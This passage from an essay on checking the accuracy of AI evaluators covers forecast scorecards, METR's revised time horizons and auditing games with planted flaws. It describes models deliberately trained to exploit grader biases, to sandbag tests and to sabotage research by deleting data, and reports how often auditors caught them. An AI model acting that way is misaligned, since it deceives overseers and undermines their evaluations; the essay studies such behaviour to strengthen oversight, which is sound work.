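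Other published scorecards are less informative about calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded 69 of its forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Bold forecasts should often fail, so without probabilities nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) has the same weakness. It marks three of an essay's eight major predictions about AI as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade.

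### Which way the errors run

| Judges | Year | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters and experts | 2022 | Tests of AI | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | 2025 | Five benchmarks | Close on two, too low on two, too high on one |
| AI Digest respondents | 2025 | Company revenue | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | 2025 | Public concern | Too high |
| Biosecurity experts | 2025 | Test of virology skills | Too low |
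| Economists and machine learning experts | 2025 | Programmers' time saved | Too high |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | 2025 | General pace of progress | Too high |

None of these people was giving an evaluator's official verdict. METR ran the programming trial, but the forecasts it scored came from other people.

In much of the record, people underestimated AI on tests and overestimated its effects in the world, but revenue and the SWE-Bench forecasts don't fit this pattern. The year and the choice of judges seem to matter at least as much as whether the judgment was about tests or real-world effects. Superforecasters in 2022 underestimated progress, while the people who wrote a scenario about explosive progress overestimated it. Some of the underestimates may also reflect a real increase in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three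 measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

The evidence is stronger for a narrower point, that a correct test result can lead to a wrong judgment about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them led Epoch's general index of AI ability.

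METR had warned against reading its numbers this way. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Naam's ratios are therefore weak evidence about whether METR measured its own tasks correctly. They suggest how wrong evaluators could be about risk if they assumed that skill on such tasks carried over fully to messier work.

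An evaluator can't correct its judgments by applying one general adjustment drawn from this record. Making every estimate of AI more alarming would have made the superforecasters' estimates in 2022 more accurate, but the economists' estimates in 2025 less accurate.

### A check on changes of mind

Outcomes can take years to arrive, but a judge's revisions provide some evidence sooner. Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% chance that a model will pass a dangerous-capability test. It expects a pilot study to move that estimate to either 50% or 20%, and considers the two equally likely. The average of those is 35%, so the evaluator should already be saying 35%. More generally, if *pₜ* is a judge's probability at time *t*, then

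*pₜ = E(pₜ₊₁ | what the judge knows at time t)*

The probability an evaluator gives today should equal the probability it expects, on average, to give tomorrow. If outsiders can reliably predict from its history that its next revisions will be upward on average, the evaluator is failing to use information it already has.

The size of the revisions matters as well. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), showed that for a judge who updates correctly,

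*E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p_T(1 − p_T)]*

where *p₀* is the first probability and *p_T* the latest. The left side measures how much the judge's opinion has moved, and the right side how much uncertainty has gone away. If a claim starts at 20% and eventually resolves, the squared movements should add up to 0.16 on average. An evaluator who went from 20% to 60%, back to 20%, to 60% again and finally to 100% would total 0.64, four times as much. One such case could be chance, but the same excess over many claims would show that the evaluator overreacts to news. Totals that are too small suggest that it reacts too little.

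The rule concerns the average revision, so estimates need not rise as often as they fall. Someone who correctly sees a small yearly risk of disaster will lower the estimate slightly in most years and raise it sharply in a few. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can seem to keep postponing a predicted date. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median date stays about six and a half years away, so each uneventful year pushes it back by a year. Tracking the probability that the event will happen by a fixed date avoids this problem.

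Passing the check also proves little by itself, because a judge who gives every question a 50% probability and ignores all news makes no predictable revisions before the outcomes are known.

### METR's changing time horizons

When METR changes its method for estimating time horizons, it gives a new estimate for an old model whose ability has stayed the same. Repeated changes in one direction would suggest that the original method was biased.

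In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists old and new estimates in minutes for these seven models, among others:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
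| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The estimates for all five models from 2025 rose and those for both versions of GPT-4 fell, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Then, in March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). After both changes, GPT-5's horizon would still be at least 24% above its original estimate, while Opus 4.5's might be below its original estimate. Two revisions in opposite directions show no obvious bias, but they are far too few to rule one out.

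Outside analysts have since found other choices that matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR estimates a task's length only from people who completed it. Including those who failed raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

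METR's trend also changes as new models come out, mostly toward faster growth. In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, so they do not form a strict series. But anyone who kept forecasting from the seven-month trend would have had to revise upward repeatedly, and could have predicted the direction of those revisions.

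METR published the seven-month figure as a description of the past, so this is not a failed forecast by METR. Some bets on acceleration would have failed too. Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

Accuracy on past results doesn't show which trend to use. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's results. The four models matched the past about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but disagreed strongly about the future. By May 2026, METR's test suite could no longer keep up with AI progress, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Revisions also become harder to check once the measure changes.

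### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027* depicted full automation of coding at the start of 2027. By February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their forecasts had moved less than the difference between these dates, because the scenario was somewhat faster than their median forecasts even when they published it. Their April 2026 update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", apparently moved the dates earlier again. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

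The November revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. This was the third revision in a row towards an earlier date. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the run is weak evidence that the forecasters had been reacting too slowly.

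The size of the surprise is more informative. Lifland and colleagues now believed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. With a calibrated model, a surprise that large happens about once in 25 times, and they are looking for what was wrong with their model.

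But the outcome that surprised the forecasters was an evaluator's judgment. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Together, these estimates imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). METR also wrote that it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, the factor from AI would be only about 1.2, which would have surprised the forecasters much less. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

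Two days after the AI Futures Project's update, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a strong shift, prompted by the same report, towards expecting AI research to be automated soon. Treating these two revisions as independent confirmation would count METR's judgment twice. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, both forecasts will have to move back for the same reason.

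### What evaluators have published about themselves

METR, UK AISI and the other safety institutes do not appear to have published scored records of their own verdicts, though a little-known record may exist. The closest example is Cotra's check of the time-horizon forecast, but that was one employee's personal forecast.

Some of METR's verdicts would be hard to score even now. In June 2026, after a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 difficult tasks, METR judged the model "likely unable" to reliably complete advanced research projects lasting several weeks without human help. It also called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but acknowledged that the tasks were too easy to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR gave no probability for the first judgment and did not say how large a departure would have counted as off-trend.

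METR publishes its data, its code and a dated list of corrections, so outsiders can check some of its numbers. For six of the seven models in the table of old and new horizons, the new estimate falls inside the old confidence interval. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old range of 4 to 16.1 minutes. This is a decent result, but the test was easy because about two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so any bias in those tasks would affect both estimates. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the old and new horizons could both be wrong even when they agree.

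## Testing evaluators on cases whose answer is known

An evaluator that waits for outcomes to check its judgments may wait years or never learn of the flaws it missed. It can learn sooner from a known-answer test, in which an organizer gives it a mix of AI models, some with flaws known only to the organizer and some with none. Medical laboratories have long tested themselves in a similar way. AI researchers started recently, and the auditors they tested have scored anywhere from perfect to worse than guessing.

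### What a clean report is worth

METR's statement in August 2026 that it had no evidence of its agents hacking third parties is only as reassuring as its scan was sensitive. Suppose a share *π* of AI systems has a dangerous flaw. An evaluation detects the flaw with sensitivity *s* and wrongly flags a sound system with probability *f*. After a clean report, the chance that the system is flawed is

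*π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]*

If one system in ten is flawed and *f* is 5%, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2.8% when sensitivity is 75%, as in the earlier example, but only to 9.5% when sensitivity is 10%. An evaluator with either sensitivity could truthfully write that it had found no evidence of a problem.

*CleanScore* (2026) measured the sensitivity of its own audit, which checks whether AI models do better on a benchmark's published questions than on other versions of the same questions. Better performance on the published ones would suggest that the models had seen them before. The researchers added artificial advantages of known size to their data and counted how often the audit detected them. With 100 questions, it never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time. A clean result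 from an audit of that size would therefore be almost no evidence that the models had not seen the published questions.

Planted cases measure an AI evaluator's sensitivity in the same way. Someone builds flaws into several models, and the share of these flaws that the evaluator finds estimates its sensitivity to flaws of that kind.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Researchers at Anthropic proposed such exercises, called auditing games, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automated grader used in its training by exploiting the grader's biases. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights (the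 numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

Anthropic applied methods from the game in later audits of its commercial models, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). But the game involved one flawed model and no sound ones, so three successes out of four show only how much teams differed on a single flaw. The game didn't measure how many other flaws they would have found or how often they would have accused a sound model.

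People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, addressed this with AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. An AI auditor found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A different AI auditor, which searched for any worrying behavior, found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic had used the hidden-goal game to develop the auditors, so their scores on it may be too high.

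### UK AISI's game with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a UK AISI game in which organizers prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Including three clean models made the game harder. The organizers gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A team of three or four auditors had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests.

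In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could prompt the models freely, read records of their work and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the auditors gave that each model was underperforming.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
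|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they flagged all three clean models and recommended Cedar, which was flawed, as the only one fit to release. Their probabilities had Brier scores of 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

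These scores probably make the auditors look more overconfident than they were. To win, they had to give every flawed model at least 90% and every clean model at most 50%, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated to improve their chances. An organizer who wants honest probabilities should use a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which gives auditors their best expected score when they report what they believe.

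The auditors made their worst mistake on Yew, a copy of a small model they already had as a trusted comparison, with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. They expected a bigger model to be more capable, so they mistook Yew's ordinary weaknesses for deliberate ones.

Even the correct verdict in the first phase rested partly on a wrong reason. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, but the auditors thought it more likely to be underperforming on a reasoning test (92%) than on those challenges (75%). Anyone scoring a known-answer test should therefore check whether the evaluator named the right flaw, since a correct verdict may be luck. That check also takes judgment, and raters can disagree. When two raters assessed an AI auditor's explanations in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), their agreement was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

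UK AISI's auditors had done better in a trial game with simpler models. They caught one of two flawed models, were moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms on three clean ones. An evaluator's sensitivity therefore depends on how hard the flaws are to find.

An evaluator's sensitivity also depends on its access to the model. The most effective method in the game was to train a model briefly on a correct answer and see whether its scores jumped, though the scores of some clean models rose too. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only send a model prompts and read its answers, and the developer decides whether they can do even that. If an evaluator measures its sensitivity with full access but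 examines a real model through a chat interface, the measured sensitivity will probably be too high.

### Test sets from 2026

Anthropic's auditors got a perfect result in January 2026 against flaws that nobody had tried to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two clean models. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results.

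The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The AI auditor's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed incriminating conversations with the other two, but left them out when it summarized thousands of records. Finding all three saboteurs is encouraging, but statistically compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%.

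AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of fourteen planted behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They had an AI auditor investigate every model sixteen times with each of thirteen sets of tools, about 11,600 investigations in all. The auditor could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool. The researchers had trained some groups of models differently from others. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group to audit and 22% on the hardest.

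AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't show how often an auditor would report a flaw in one. Some of its flawed models may also show their flaws too rarely. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen of the smaller models released with AuditBench and required each to show its stated behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and far more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. If a model hardly ever shows its planted flaw, an auditor who finds nothing may be right, but the organizer will record a miss. Organizers therefore need to confirm that each planted flaw appears reliably before the test begins.

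### Laboratories and fingerprint examiners

Medical and chemical laboratories routinely take proficiency tests. An organizer sends each laboratory a portion of the same sample, such as blood containing a certain amount of lead. The organizer then compares each laboratory's result, *x*, with an assigned value, *X*, by calculating

*z = (x − X) / σ*

where *σ* is the spread that the organizer considers acceptable. By the usual convention, a result between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 requires action. American rules for clinical laboratories require staff to handle these samples in the same way as patients' samples. They also forbid laboratories to discuss their results with each other before the deadline.

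Fingerprint examiners are closer to AI evaluators, because they reach their verdicts by judgment. Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 of them in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011). Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs, and the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger. They could also call a comparison inconclusive, which did not count as an error.

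A single error rate would have hidden how much more often the examiners missed true matches than made false ones. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85% missed at least one true match. The researchers needed about 4,000 comparisons between different fingers to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. They also found that a second examiner working independently would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones. Second opinions worked well because the examiners mostly made different errors, unlike the AI graders that Kohli studied.

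### Scoring against consensus or against the truth

Organizers of proficiency tests don't always know the true value. When they don't, they may use the participants' average as the assigned value, but then the test can't detect an error shared by all the participants.

Comparing evaluators with their group's average can't reveal a bias they all share. The three invented evaluators, A, B and C, answered 45%, 50% and 55% when the truth was 80%. A and C were only five points from the group's average of 50%, and B matched it, but all three were at least 25 points below the truth. In the earlier notation, subtracting the group's average, *q + b + ē*, from one evaluator's answer, *q + b + eᵢ*, cancels the shared bias *b* and leaves only the noise, *eᵢ − ē*.

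A consensus test can even penalize the only participant who is right. If a fourth evaluator had correctly answered 80%, the average would have risen to 57.5%, and that evaluator would have been 22.5 points away from it, farther than any of those who were wrong. Such a test would also have penalized a laboratory that measured the speed of light correctly in 1940.

A reference value avoids this because it doesn't depend on the participants' answers. In chemistry, an organizer can weigh out the lead before adding it to the sample. In AI evaluation, an organizer can build a flaw into a model and confirm that the model shows it.

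### Joint tests by safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes already runs exercises in which several members test the same AI models. In the pilot, according to the network, members ran the tests on two software platforms, documented their methods and discussed how differences between them had affected the results. The next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, aimed to move towards a common approach and to compare AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

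A later exercise tested AI agents in several languages. According to results published by UK AISI, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other.

These exercises can reveal noise. If two institutes test the same model and get 35% and 57%, at least one result is inaccurate. But if every institute gets 57%, the true rate could still be 30% or 80%, since the tasks might be unrealistic or the graders too strict. Comparing AI graders with people gives a partial check, although people may make the same errors.

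The network's members have also reached consensus on principles such as reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Reproducibility makes noise easier to find, but even a perfectly reproducible test can be biased.

The network could fairly easily add cases with known answers. One member could build a few flawed models and a few clean ones, sit out that part of the exercise, and score the other members' answers. The spread of those answers would measure the members' noise, and the gap between their average and the truth would measure their shared bias.

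### Twelve planted cases

Suppose an evaluator examines twelve models, each with one planted flaw, and finds nine of the flaws. Its estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. An evaluator with a true sensitivity of 43% would have about a 2.5% chance of finding nine or more flaws, and one with a true sensitivity of 95% would have about a 2.5% chance of finding nine or fewer.

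That range is too wide for most decisions. If one system in ten is flawed and the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the chance that a system it passes is flawed is about 6% at the lower end of the range and 0.6% at the upper end. Twelve cases are enough to identify an evaluator that misses almost every flaw, but too few to distinguish a mediocre evaluator from an excellent one.

| Planted flaws | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
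|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 43% to 95% |
| 24 | 18 | 53% to 90% |
| 48 | 36 | 60% to 86% |
| 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% |
| 300 | 225 | 70% to 80% |

The number of cases needed for a margin of error *d* is roughly *1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²*, where *s* is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 75%, a margin of ten points takes about 72 cases and a margin of five points about 288. A reasonable goal is 70 to 100 cases. An evaluator that only wants to show that its sensitivity is above 90% can do so with 95% confidence using just 29 cases, provided it finds the flaw in every one.

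These figures assume that the cases are independent. AuditBench's 56 models contain only fourteen behaviors, each in four models. If an auditor's results on those four correlate at 0.5, the 56 models count as only about 22 independent cases. Giving the same twelve models to more teams doesn't solve the problem, because every team is tested on the same twelve flaws.

Evaluators could share the work of building cases. If each of the network's ten members built eight flawed models and shared them with the other nine, each member would have 72 models to examine. Examining the models takes more work than building them. UK AISI's auditors spent an average of 32 person-hours on each model in the first phase, and at that rate one person would need more than a year to examine 72.

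### Why the test needs clean cases

An evaluator that calls every model dangerous will find all the planted flaws, but its perfect sensitivity is useless because it also flags every safe model. A test can reveal this problem only if it includes models known to be safe.

Suppose the organizer adds twelve clean models to the twelve flawed ones, and the evaluator flags three of the clean ones. Its false-alarm rate is 25%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 57%. If one real system in ten were flawed, only a quarter of the evaluator's warnings would be correct, and developers would soon ignore them.

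False alarms matter more as flaws become rarer. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that 25 auditors, across 104 audits, flagged 51% of flawed cases and 31% of clean ones. At those rates, if only 1% of real cases were flawed, fewer than 2% of the auditors' flags would be correct.

Where flaws are rare, a test may need more clean cases than flawed ones. An evaluator that raised no false alarms on twelve clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%. The organizer should also keep the number of flawed models secret, because an evaluator that knew there were twelve could stop looking after finding the twelfth.

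Cases labelled clean must contain no flaws. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an AI auditor correctly flagged several items that the researchers had meant to be clean. One report, for example, claimed a test run that nobody had carried out. The researchers found such mistakes partly by reading every flag on a supposedly clean item in two of their studies. If they had counted these flags as false alarms, they would have blamed the auditor for their own errors.

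### Planted flaws may be too easy

An evaluator that finds 75% of planted flaws may find far fewer natural ones. There is good evidence that the way researchers plant a flaw affects how easily others can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and tried to make each quirk appear about equally often with every method. Then they looked for the quirks with four techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

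The techniques' success depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into a model's ordinary training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. The study's results don't provide a correction factor, because the models were far smaller than the systems evaluators judge and the study tested specific techniques instead of complete audits. But they are a strong reason not to treat an evaluator's score on one set of planted flaws as its sensitivity to all flaws.

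Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided on its own to underperform might reason about this in writing, where auditors could read it. Their own models had learned to underperform directly and didn't need to reason about it. But a model that reasons about its strategy might also adapt to the auditors' methods, so Taylor and colleagues could not say which kind of model would be easier to catch.

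Organizers can reduce the problem by planting flaws in several ways and reporting the results separately. For AuditBench's AI auditor, the 22% on the hardest group is a safer guide than the overall average, though natural flaws could be harder still. Organizers can also check how realistic their models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes testing whether a flawed model reliably shows the flaw and whether it has kept its general abilities. Several earlier studies measured little besides the flaw.

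Real flaws discovered late would be even better test cases than planted ones. A developer could give an evaluator an old version of a model that turned out to have a serious problem, provided the evaluator's staff had not heard about it. There may never be many such cases, but even ten would show whether the planted flaws had been much too easy to find.

### Trying harder during a test

People who know they are taking a test may work longer and more carefully than usual. They may also become more suspicious, which would raise both their sensitivity and their false-alarm rate. UK AISI's auditors knew they were playing a game against opponents who wanted to fool them, which may help explain why they suspected all three clean models.

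The best remedy is to hide the test among ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this since 2015 by sending its examiners mock cases that look like real ones. A developer could similarly give an evaluator a flawed model and present it as an upcoming release. The evaluator's director would have to agree in advance and stop staff from publishing a verdict on the fake release. The test would be harder to hide from embedded evaluators, who might notice that nobody at the company was working on the model.

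When a blind test isn't practical, the organizer can at least limit the evaluator to the hours, staff and tools it uses in a normal evaluation. If METR's staff spent weeks on each model in a test, the results would not show what they could detect in a light review, such as their October review of Anthropic's report.

Neither remedy helps if the organizer and the evaluator overlook the same dangers. If both think only of agents that copy themselves to outside computers, the organizer will plant only models that try to do so, and the evaluator may get a perfect score without being tested on any other danger.

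## Looking for assumptions that no evaluator questions

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded the following March, and its investigators found that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles after the 1991 Gulf War. The agencies had argued fiercely over details, such as whether Iraq wanted aluminum tubes to enrich uranium or to build rockets. But none of them seriously considered that Iraq might have given up its weapons. A known-answer test would probably not have helped, because whoever designed it would almost certainly have believed in the weapons too.

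### How the Iraq estimate went wrong

Saddam had used poison gas in his war with Iran, and after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that his nuclear program had been far more advanced than Western agencies had thought. Iraq then spent years lying to the inspectors. Because of this history, the analysts expected Iraq to restart its weapons programs when the inspectors left in 1998. They read ambiguous evidence, such as purchases of equipment with both military and civilian uses, as a sign that it had.

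Some conclusions depended on a chain of earlier guesses. The October estimate said that Iraq might have as much as 500 metric tons of chemical weapons and had added much of this in the past year. Analysts inferred the recent growth mainly from satellite photographs that seemed to show chemical munitions being moved. They thought the munitions were chemical partly because a certain kind of tanker truck was nearby. A review after the war concluded that the activity was probably routine. The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and analysts who didn't know this may have mistaken more photographs for more activity. An AI evaluator would make the same error if it searched harder for cheating, found more, and reported that cheating had increased.

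All of this reasoning assumed that Saddam was obstructing the inspectors because he had weapons to hide. Analysts who believed this could treat a lack of evidence as proof of clever concealment. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2011), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, quotes a CIA memo stating that years of fruitless searches for biological weapons units "indicate they are well hidden".

An example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a country has weapons, and that each search has a 10% chance of finding them if they exist. Ten independent searches that find nothing should lower their confidence to 76%, and thirty should lower it to 28%. But analysts who assume that the country can hide its weapons from any search will still be 90% sure after a thousand such searches.

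Saddam apparently wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons, while he tried to persuade the United Nations to lift its sanctions. His scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger if he found out. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed this before the war.

Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also seem to have believed that Iraq had the weapons. They knew the same history, which made the same conclusion plausible. They also exchanged reports without revealing their sources, so several services could repeat one informant's story and appear to confirm it. Germany's service controlled the most important informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who invented an account of mobile biological laboratories. One American analyst recalled that colleagues working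 on chemical weapons had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a program, until Curveball's claims about biological weapons persuaded them otherwise.

A few people did doubt the consensus that the weapons existed. Corbyn, in *My statement on Sir John Chilcot's report*, points out that a later British inquiry credited the politician Robin Cook with showing that someone could reach a different conclusion from the same intelligence.

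### What the inquiries blamed

According to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005), the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that "groupthink" had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons. The committee found that the agencies had not used their formal ways of challenging a consensus, such as appointing a devil's advocate. The agencies also finished their estimate of Iraq's weapons in under three weeks, when three to six months was normal. They did not ask outside experts to review it, and one official said that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

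In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb judged that analysts had reasonably started by assuming Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but had then come to demand proof that it did not. Nuclear analysts told the commission that only a reliable, very well-placed informant could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Yet when informants said there were no weapons, the CIA tended to dismiss them as repeating the official Iraqi line.

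Lord Butler's review of British intelligence found no deliberate distortion by politicians and described any blame as collective, according to the Acronym Institute's summary. His committee criticized over-reliance on questionable human sources, according to the Arms Control Association.

Jervis disagrees with much of this. Groupthink, strictly speaking, happens in small, close-knit groups, whereas many of the analysts worked alone or in large groups whose members kept changing. Jervis also doubts that the inquiries would have condemned the same methods if the weapons had turned up. In his view, the analysts should have said that Iraq probably had the weapons, but with much less certainty. He writes that the evidence was good enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction.

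Others put more weight on political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggested, but did not prove, undue influence. Rovner (2012) blamed policy pressure more directly. Jervis replies that the agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam with al-Qaeda, and that foreign services made the same mistake without such pressure. But he thinks politics mattered more towards the end. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no weapons programs, yet neither the British nor the American services reconsidered. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, suspects that American officers had stopped working seriously on the question because they knew the war would happen anyway.

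Jervis argues convincingly that better analysis in October 2002 would have changed the agencies' confidence more than their conclusion. His argument is weaker for the following months, because enough failed searches can change the conclusion too, as in the example above. An AI evaluator may likewise have good reasons to adopt an assumption, but it also needs to decide what evidence would make it abandon that assumption.

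### How groups settle on an answer

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink from case histories such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that close-knit groups under stress, especially those with forceful leaders, value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. Later research supports only parts of this. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated historians' accounts of major political decisions. Poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but close-knit groups and outside threats did not, which is fairly encouraging for evaluators because procedures are easier to change than how close-knit a group is.

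Groups can also go wrong without any pressure to agree. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Given all the facts, one candidate was clearly the best. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, so the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

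| What members read | Members who preferred the best candidate before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Part of the facts, pointing most members to the same wrong candidate | 25% | 24% |
| Part of the facts, pointing members to different wrong candidates | 21% | 12% |

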